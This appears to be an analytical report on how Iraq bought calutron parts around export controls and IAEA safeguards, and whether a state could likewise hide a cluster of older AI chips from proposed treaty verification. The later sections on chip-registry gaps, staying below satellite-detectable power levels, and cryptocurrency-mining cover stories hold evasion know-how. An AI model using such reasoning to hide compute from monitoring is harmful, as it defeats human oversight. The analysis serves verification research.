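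### Iraq's purchases under today's rules

The table applies the present rules to the main things Iraq bought for the calutrons.

| Purchase | On a list today? | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Ion source and collector pieces | Yes, if the government regards them as calutron parts | Licence and safeguards |
| High-voltage and magnet power supplies | Yes, above set limits of power and stability | Licence |
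| Diffusion pumps | Yes, the large ones | Licence |
| Machine tools | The more precise ones | Licence for these, catch-all for the rest |
| Rough iron for magnets | Finished pole pieces only | Catch-all |
| Hollow copper conductor | No | Catch-all |
| Graphite below nuclear grade | No | Catch-all |
| Factory buildings at Tarmiya | No | Catch-all, or national rules on technical assistance |
| Uranium concentrate | Yes, as nuclear material | Licence and reports to the IAEA |

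The rules for power supplies have changed the most. When Universal Voltronics sold Iraq six units in 1988, the company itself judged whether the buyer's letter about radio-frequency equipment was believable. Published accounts give the voltage stability of five of the units but not their current, so the units would probably be on a control list today. If they were, the American government would decide whether to allow the sale. It should first obtain a statement of how and where the units would be used, and a promise that neither they nor "any replica thereof" will serve a nuclear explosive or an enrichment plant outside safeguards. Iraq copied the Voltronics units for an enrichment plant of that kind.

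A government hiding a bomb program will sign a false promise, but officials are also supposed to check whether the goods suit the stated use and whether that use suits the buyer. In Britain, for example, the export licensing office assesses applications for trigger-list goods together with a government unit that specialises in non-proliferation, according to ECJU's guidance for exporters, *Export of nuclear equipment, material and technology*. Such specialists might have asked why a directorate for industrial supply needed such a steady voltage for radio-frequency heating.

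However, Iraq would have looked like a good customer in other respects. A licensing officer first checks whether the buyer's country belongs to the NPT and has safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, and in 1988 Iraq met both conditions. The group's members write that almost all their refusals have concerned states with nuclear programs outside safeguards. Officers should also consider whether the buyer has engaged in secret procurement. American intelligence had information about Iraq's buying network by 1987, so the decision might have depended on whether that information reached the licensing office.

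Today, the four governments whose firms sold Iraq high-voltage power supplies would each receive export license applications. These governments routinely tell each other only about refusals, so if all four approved, each would know only about the few units its own firms were selling.

The lists have changed much less for the heavy materials. The twenty materials on the dual-use list include neither iron nor copper. Finished magnet poles are now on the trigger list, but Iraq imported rough pieces. The group's members have agreed that exporters should not be able to get around the dual-use controls by shipping component parts, but they are still looking for a workable definition of the term. A licensing officer who had the foundry's drawing would therefore need some other reason to connect the iron with a calutron.

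The most troubling case is the hollow copper conductor, which was one of the clearest signs of the program's scale. Outokumpu could sell the same 800 tonnes today without a licence unless it or the Finnish government suspected a weapons use.

The new entries would probably have led to a series of licence applications from 1982, mostly for electrical equipment, pumps and machine tools. They might not have stopped the program, given how much controlled equipment the centrifuge group obtained.

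### New powers for inspectors

The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in May 1997, is a voluntary agreement that adds to a state's existing safeguards. It would have mattered most at Tuwaitha. A state that accepts it must describe every building on its nuclear sites, even those without nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to see any of them at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection. Inspectors had no such routine right in the 1980s.

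The state must also declare any factory that makes electromagnetic separators. Iraq could have lied about all of this, but a false description gives inspectors something to check.

The Protocol also requires a state to report each export of specified nuclear equipment, with its quantity and the place where the buyer intends to use it. The importing state must confirm the sale if the IAEA asks. This arrangement resembles the double reporting that the UN imposed on Iraq. Under the version the UK government (2024) published, Britain also reports exports of uranium concentrate to any state without nuclear weapons once they exceed ten tonnes in a year. Iraq's purchases from Niger and Portugal were each about twenty times that amount.

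But the required reports do not cover dual-use goods, which made up most of Iraq's purchases. In 2004, after investigators exposed the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, the IAEA set up a small unit to study nuclear-related trade. Some governments have arranged for companies to tell the unit about suspicious enquiries. This reporting is voluntary and depends on firms noticing something odd.

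Environmental sampling might have been the most effective tool against calutrons. Since 1996, inspectors have routinely wiped surfaces at declared plants and sent the cloths to laboratories that can measure the isotopes in individual particles. Because a calutron wastes so much of its uranium, traces are likely to spread beyond the machine. The Protocol also lets inspectors take samples at other places they visit. It allows sampling over wide areas too, which might in principle detect a plant at an unknown location, but the IAEA's board must first approve the procedures and has not done so.

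Sampling has revealed undeclared activities. In 2019, IAEA samples from a warehouse in Tehran's Turquzabad district contained particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. Laboratory results can also be hard to explain, as were the traces of 93% enriched uranium from Tuwaitha in the early 1990s.

By 2025 the Additional Protocol was in force in more than 140 states. Iraq brought it into force in 2012. Argentina and Brazil, which both enrich uranium, had not accepted it. Iran applied it provisionally until February 2021. The IAEA (2026) reported to its board that it stopped all verification work in Iran when Israel began its attacks on 13 June 2025.

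### Can lists stop a determined state?

The American nuclear scholar R. Scott Kemp argues that export controls cannot reliably prevent proliferation. His main example is the centrifuge. In 1960 the engineer Gernot Zippe described a workable machine in a report for the University of Virginia, and the report became public. Kemp studied nine countries that learned to build centrifuges but were not known to be seeking weapons at the time. Australia's program began with two people and had no more than six researchers in its first three years. Kemp concludes that public information and basic industrial technology are enough to build centrifuges.

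This argument should apply even more to calutrons, which are simpler machines. The Nuclear Suppliers Group accepts part of it in practice. Its technical experts also discuss removing items that have become too widely available to control, according to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a briefing from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna.

However, learning to build a working machine is very different from building a plant. Iraq had the published literature and a great deal of money, but after nine years its calutron plant had barely begun to produce, and its centrifuge group had needed German help. Australia had much stronger industry. Basic technology may eventually be enough, but the delay gives other governments time to act.

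Defenders of control lists reply that the lists lengthen this delay. Some of the best evidence comes from Iraq's laser enrichment work. In 1994 Iraqi scientists and officials told inspectors about their difficulties. The IAEA concluded that export controls and voluntary refusals by suppliers had "severely hampered" the work by keeping Iraq from buying critical equipment, especially copper vapour lasers. The Iraqis had some reason to play down what they had achieved, and the laser program was small. But Iraqi officials said the fear of attracting attention had also counted against gaseous diffusion.

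Control lists can also push a state towards whatever they omit. Controls on other enrichment methods made the uncontrolled calutron more attractive to Iraq. Such lists may still help if the alternative is slower or easier to detect, as a calutron plant should be.

Lists also produce evidence, because a licence application gives officials a named buyer, a stated use and usually an address. If any of these is false, the application can later help show that the buyer meant to deceive. This is probably the stronger argument for lists in the Iraqi case, since the new entries would have created official records even of sales that governments approved. Someone would still have had to collect the records and recognise what the goods had in common.

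### Rules written after the event

The Nuclear Suppliers Group describes its first guidelines as a response to India's nuclear test, its dual-use list as a response to the discoveries in Iraq, and its catch-all rule as a response to the exposure of the Khan network. Albright wrote in 2001 that Western governments closed specific loopholes only after a major scandal, and that vigilance, especially among companies, was often short-lived.

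The calutron was decades old and its design was public, but the suppliers' control lists had no detailed entries for the calutron's ordinary-looking parts until after Iraq had bought those parts.

Lists can also cover methods before anyone uses them for weapons. The present trigger list has chapters on laser and plasma separation, though no state is known to have made enough material for a bomb with either. Because the trigger list is illustrative, it can also apply to equipment specially designed for a method it does not describe. The dual-use list lacks this flexibility, so if a state chose an unexpected method and bought ordinary parts for it, as Iraq did, governments would have to rely on the catch-all rule until they wrote new entries.

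Adding new entries has also become harder, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group and similar groups for other weapons decide by consensus. The European Commission (2025) wrote that these groups agreed on only a few changes in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025), the European Union therefore used its 2025 update to add goods that its members supported but the groups could not agree on. Exporters in the EU now need licences for some goods that the groups' common lists leave out.

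## Could a cluster of older AI chips escape notice in the same way?

Iraq hid a weapons program by using calutrons, a technology that outsiders had stopped watching. Some researchers now want governments to watch for secret AI projects, mainly by tracking advanced computer chips. Most rules and proposals identify those chips by their speed, so a state that gathered a large number of slow, old ones might also go unnoticed.

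### Why would anyone look for large clusters?

AI accelerators are chips designed for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Training is the computation that turns data into a working model, and for the most capable models it uses thousands of accelerators for months. A cluster is a group of accelerators that one operator can use together.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that some dangers of AI, such as easier access to weapons of mass destruction, might persuade even rival states to accept common rules. For example, they might agree to test every very large model for such dangers before releasing it widely. But a state that kept this rule would lose ground if its rival cheated, so each side would want to know whether the other was using its declared clusters as it claimed and whether it had undeclared ones. Iraq's calutron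 plants were the nuclear equivalent of an undeclared cluster.

AI also depends on data and algorithms, but chips are easier to control because they are physical objects. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, add that states can see one another's investments in computing and electricity without cooperation. They can't reliably see what the computers are calculating.

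No international agreement of this kind exists yet, but export controls already restrict some AI chips and not others.

### How the rules decide which chips count

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview on export policy, the analyst Jimmy Goodrich recalled that the controls began at the level of the A100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. Officials rewrote the technical limits in 2023, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*.

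The limits use a measure called total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2022, performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The main performance limit in the 2023 export rule was 4,800. The A100 is just above it at about 5,000, but the V100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2017, reaches only 2,000. The V100 also falls below the rule's lower limits for chips with high performance for their area. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that exporters also had to notify the government about some chips just below the limits.

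In January 2026 American officials relaxed their rules on selling mid-range chips to China. They had previously presumed that they would refuse licence applications for these chips, but now consider them case by case if the TPP is below 21,000 and the memory is not too fast (Federal Register, 2026). The new limit is more than four times the A100's rating and high enough to include Nvidia's H200.

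A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency, said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by using chips remotely, through data centres in other countries (BIS 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million, the rating of about 760 H100s. The threshold applies to the total across data centres that are linked to work as one.

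This rule adds up the performance of many chips, which should make it harder to evade with slower ones, but it applies only to shipments of chips on the control list. A data centre with 79,000 V100s would have a combined TPP of about 158 million, thirteen times the threshold. Given the 2023 limits, an exporter could supply them all without a licence under this rule. The gap is understandable, since the American rules are meant to keep the best chips from Chinese companies, not to find secret clusters.

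Proposals for international agreements rely more on tracking chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight of them and found that seven include a registry of where chips are. The proposals differ on which chips a registry should cover:

| Proposal | What counts |
|---|---|
| Baker, 2023 | "Cutting-edge", AI-specialised chips |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Clusters with the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, even if spread over many sites |
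| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s |

The 2025 definition by Baker and colleagues avoids naming today's leading chips, because hardware that is industrial now may be ordinary consumer equipment in a few years. Their threshold therefore rises as chips improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, instead sets a fixed limit equivalent to 16 H100s. Any cluster above it would have to be in a monitored building, whatever the age of its chips. Sixteen H100s perform about 15,800 trillion operations a second, so 51 A100s or 127 V100s would also exceed the limit.

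### Has anyone compared old chips with calutrons?

The literature on AI treaties discusses the Iraqi program for a different reason, the problem of undeclared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, and that this led governments to strengthen the system. He counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be hidden nuclear facilities. Tips from intelligence agencies mainly prompted the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran, while in Iraq the inspectors had special powers from the Security Council after a war.

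Baker then describes how inspectors could follow each AI chip from the factory to its data centre and watch its destruction at the end of its life. He suggests that operators could also store old chips for some time before destroying them, so that any stolen ones would be "unusable or obsolete". This makes sense if the only worry is frontier AI, but it assumes that an obsolete chip is harmless, as many experts assumed about the calutron.

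Nobody seems to have published this narrower comparison, which is an inference from the Iraqi record and from how current proposals define chips.

### Where the comparison holds

Calutron parts were on no control list when Iraq bought them, and V100s are below the American limits of 2023. The A100 is still above those limits, but the January 2026 change shows official concern shifting to faster chips as they appear. Governments have limited staff and will naturally assign them to watch the newest products.

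Governments also know little about chips that companies have already sold. Goodrich compared checking data centres without a record of where they and the chips are to "finding a needle in a haystack". The best public figures come from the research group Epoch AI, and Koopmanschap and Barten use them to estimate how much could be hidden. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further work, and treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

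A million chips is a loose limit, since a cluster of 32,000 would be about 3% of it. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and the large data centres that Epoch has located hold only 15% of the total. Since the count covers frontier chips, it probably leaves out most V100s, which are now nine years old.

Old chips are also easier to collect without notice. Nvidia knows who first bought its V100s, but a data centre that replaces them can sell them to almost anyone. A buyer could take a few hundred from each of many sellers, much as Iraq split its orders for power supplies among seven firms. No seller would see the total, and few would have a reason to ask about other purchases.

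Experts may pay too little attention to old chips, though the evidence for this is mixed. Koopmanschap and Barten restrict their analysis to AI accelerators, and in one passage they say that this excludes older chips without built-in security features. They leave open whether those chips could be used to break an agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts every chip by its performance, so some specialists already take older chips into account.

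Even if inspectors found the old chips, they would still need to know what the chips were doing. Many proposals rely on security features inside newer chips to record this. Baker and colleagues think that inspectors could instead attach devices to existing hardware to intercept the data passing between chips or measure their power use, but engineers still have to build and test much of this equipment.

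### Can many weak chips replace a few strong ones?

Calutrons were inefficient, but they worked if a state built enough of them. Many older chips can similarly substitute for fewer newer ones, because engineers already divide the training of a large model among thousands of chips.

The best recent example is the CloudMatrix 384 from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. It joins 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators with optical links. Each accelerator is about a third as fast as the Nvidia chip it competed with in 2025, but the system holds more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's 72-chip rack and is about 1.7 times as fast overall. By estimates published that year, it draws nearly four times as much electricity as the rack, or more than twice as much for the same work. Scher and colleagues name the CloudMatrix 384 among the systems their treaty would cover.

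The Huawei system supports only part of the comparison, because its chips are weak but not old. Huawei designed them together with a fast new network, which a cluster of second-hand V100s would lack. When engineers divide a task among more chips, the chips spend more time exchanging results, so the slower links of 2017 would waste more of the cluster's speed. The H100 can also train models in an 8-bit format that the V100 and A100 lack, at twice its 16-bit speed, so comparisons based on 16-bit speed understate its advantage.

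A state could also spread its chips over many small sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues, however, that such a network would need tens of thousands of separate installations, with technicians visiting each one, and that at least one technician would probably report it.

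Iraq's experience makes this reply less reassuring. Most of the program's thousands of workers knew little beyond their own part, and none is known to have told outsiders about the calutrons until after the war. A technician who services racks in an ordinary-looking building may know just as little about the larger project.

### How chips differ from iron and copper

Iraq relied on buying goods that looked innocent, such as rough blocks of iron that it finished at home. A buyer can't do the same with an AI accelerator, which leaves the factory as a finished product with a model name, so any computer engineer can tell what it is for. V100s have uses besides AI, such as weather modeling and scientific simulation, but all of them are large-scale computing.

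Iraq also copied equipment it could not safely buy in quantity, such as high-voltage power supplies. Very few countries could copy AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory, and that the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Governments could follow every new chip from these few firms to its destination, which was never possible for copper.

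However, this concentration helps mostly with chips that the factories have not yet sold. A state that collects V100s today is buying chips that left the factory years ago, and no new control at TSMC can affect them. Old sales records would still give investigators a list of first buyers and a total for each model, whereas nobody could have compiled a list of everyone who owned suitable iron.

### How much power would older chips need?

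Older chips do less work for each unit of electricity, so a cluster built from them has to be larger. The difference follows from Nvidia's own figures for speed and power. At 16-bit precision the H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second and draws up to 700 watts. The A100 manages 312 trillion at 400 watts, and the V100 manages 125 trillion at 300 watts. To match 10,000 H100s, an operator would need:

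10,000 × 989 / 312 ≈ 32,000 A100s

10,000 × 989 / 125 ≈ 79,000 V100s

Multiplying the number of chips of each type by the power of one chip gives 7 MW for the H100s, 12.7 MW for the A100s and 24 MW for the V100s.

The servers that hold the chips also power ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards. Nvidia's standard eight-chip servers draw at most 10.2 kW with H100s, 6.5 kW with A100s and 3.5 kW with V100s. More power goes to cooling, to the switches that connect the servers, and to losses in the building's electrical equipment. The last column of the table includes an assumed 30% for these, though a modern facility might need less and an improvised one more.

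| Chip | Number needed | Chips alone | Servers | Whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 10,000 | 7 MW | 13 MW | 17 MW |
| A100 (2020) | 32,000 | 12.7 MW | 26 MW | 33 MW |
| V100 (2017) | 79,000 | 24 MW | 35 MW | 45 MW |

The server figure for the H100 agrees with *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. The V100 cluster would need almost 10,000 servers instead of 1,250, and about three times the rack space. It would also break down more often because it has more parts.

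Using chips from 2026 would instead reduce the power needed. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, though from the V100 to the H100 it grew by only about 1.3 a year at 16-bit precision. At these rates, chips released four years after the H100 could do the same work with 1.1 to 2.6 MW, a ninth or less of what the V100s would need. Assuming the same overheads as for the H100, the whole site would draw roughly 3 to 6 MW.

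This range matters because satellites find large data centres much more easily than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program looked for data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 MW and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. On these figures, a new cluster equal to 10,000 H100s might escape detection by satellite, while the same computing power in V100s would draw well above 10 MW. Old chips are harder than new ones to catch with a list but easier to catch by their electricity use.

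### Would the cost put a state off?

The V100 cluster would use about 28 MW more than the H100 cluster. Over a year of continuous running, the extra electricity would come to about 250 million kilowatt-hours and cost about $25 million at 10 cents each. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost more than $300 million. An annual electricity bill equal to 8% of that price would hardly stop a state that could not buy H100s. Iraq likewise accepted the calutron's high power consumption.

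Running costs are therefore a poor guide to what a determined government will do. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reaches a similar judgement about hiding a data centre on the seabed. Such a site would make sense only for an operator that cared more about concealment than about cost or performance, but the paper does not rule it out for that reason. It identifies the constant repairs that large training runs require as the greatest obstacle. Old chips would make this worse. Mines and excavated caverns would be much easier to service, and their operators could generate their own power and pass the digging off as ordinary construction.

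### Smaller clusters

The power needed for old chips is a useful sign only if the cluster is large. Frontier AI companies were already training with close to 100,000 high-end chips by early 2025. Matching 100,000 H100s would take 790,000 V100s and about 450 MW, more than two and a half times the capacity of Tarmiya's substation. A secret project on that scale seems implausible.

But some proposed limits are far lower. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of January 2025. If 1,000 V100s ran at half their top speed, they would perform:

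1,000 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 6.25 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

At that rate they would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 185 days. Slow links might stretch this to a year. The whole site would draw about 0.6 MW, in the range where the satellite test failed. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a data centre of about 1 MW typically uses the same kind of air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

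Iraq needed dozens of calutrons and tens of megawatts for a single bomb a year, and a plant a hundredth of that size would have been useless for making weapons. By contrast, the computing an AI system needs for a given ability falls as algorithms improve. Older chips need more electricity for the same computation, but better algorithms may make up for this within a few years.

### Which indicators weaken and which strengthen?

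A list of fast chips is much less useful for detecting a cluster of old ones. A registry that begins with new production would miss the old chips, which were sold before it existed. A registry that counted every accelerator by performance would do better, but someone would first have to find the chips already sold.

Electricity becomes a stronger indicator, as does the equipment an operator must buy to handle it. A 45 MW site needs large transformers and switchgear. At Tarmiya, Iraq put its transformers indoors and buried the power line. A data centre can do the same, but nearly all its electricity becomes heat, which it must release somewhere. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, where cooling towers would look odd because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. A V100 site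 might be three times as large, which is still well under 18,500 square metres. Only an unusual location, such as underwater, would remove this clue. The study of underwater data centres finds that heat sensors would be of little use except in very shallow or calm water, and suggests that watching the few firms that make pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables would be more reliable.

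Baker suggested in 2023 that monitors should follow purchases of equipment for data centres. This would be the counterpart of watching for copper conductor and high-voltage supplies in the 1980s, and it has the same weakness, because transformers and chillers also have many buyers. Baker and colleagues prefer to count chips because electricity has so many other uses. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the American government identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. These sites run day and night at a steady load, as a training cluster does. An operator with 45 MW of V100s could therefore claim to be mining cryptocurrency, and both the power bill and the rows of computers would be consistent with that claim.

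Iraq used the same kind of story at Tarmiya, where the power supply was almost four times what the V100 site would need. Even the builders, who saw the transformers, did not work out what Tarmiya was for.

Inspections would have to follow quickly when a site's power use did not match the explanation given for it. Uppsala University (2026) has proposed a monitoring network that would combine power-grid data with chip export records and could trigger inspections automatically when the figures looked wrong. No government would have to accuse another first, which was one of the steps that failed in Iraq. The network would still depend on power data from the state under suspicion, and a state that generated its own electricity could keep its cluster off the grid.
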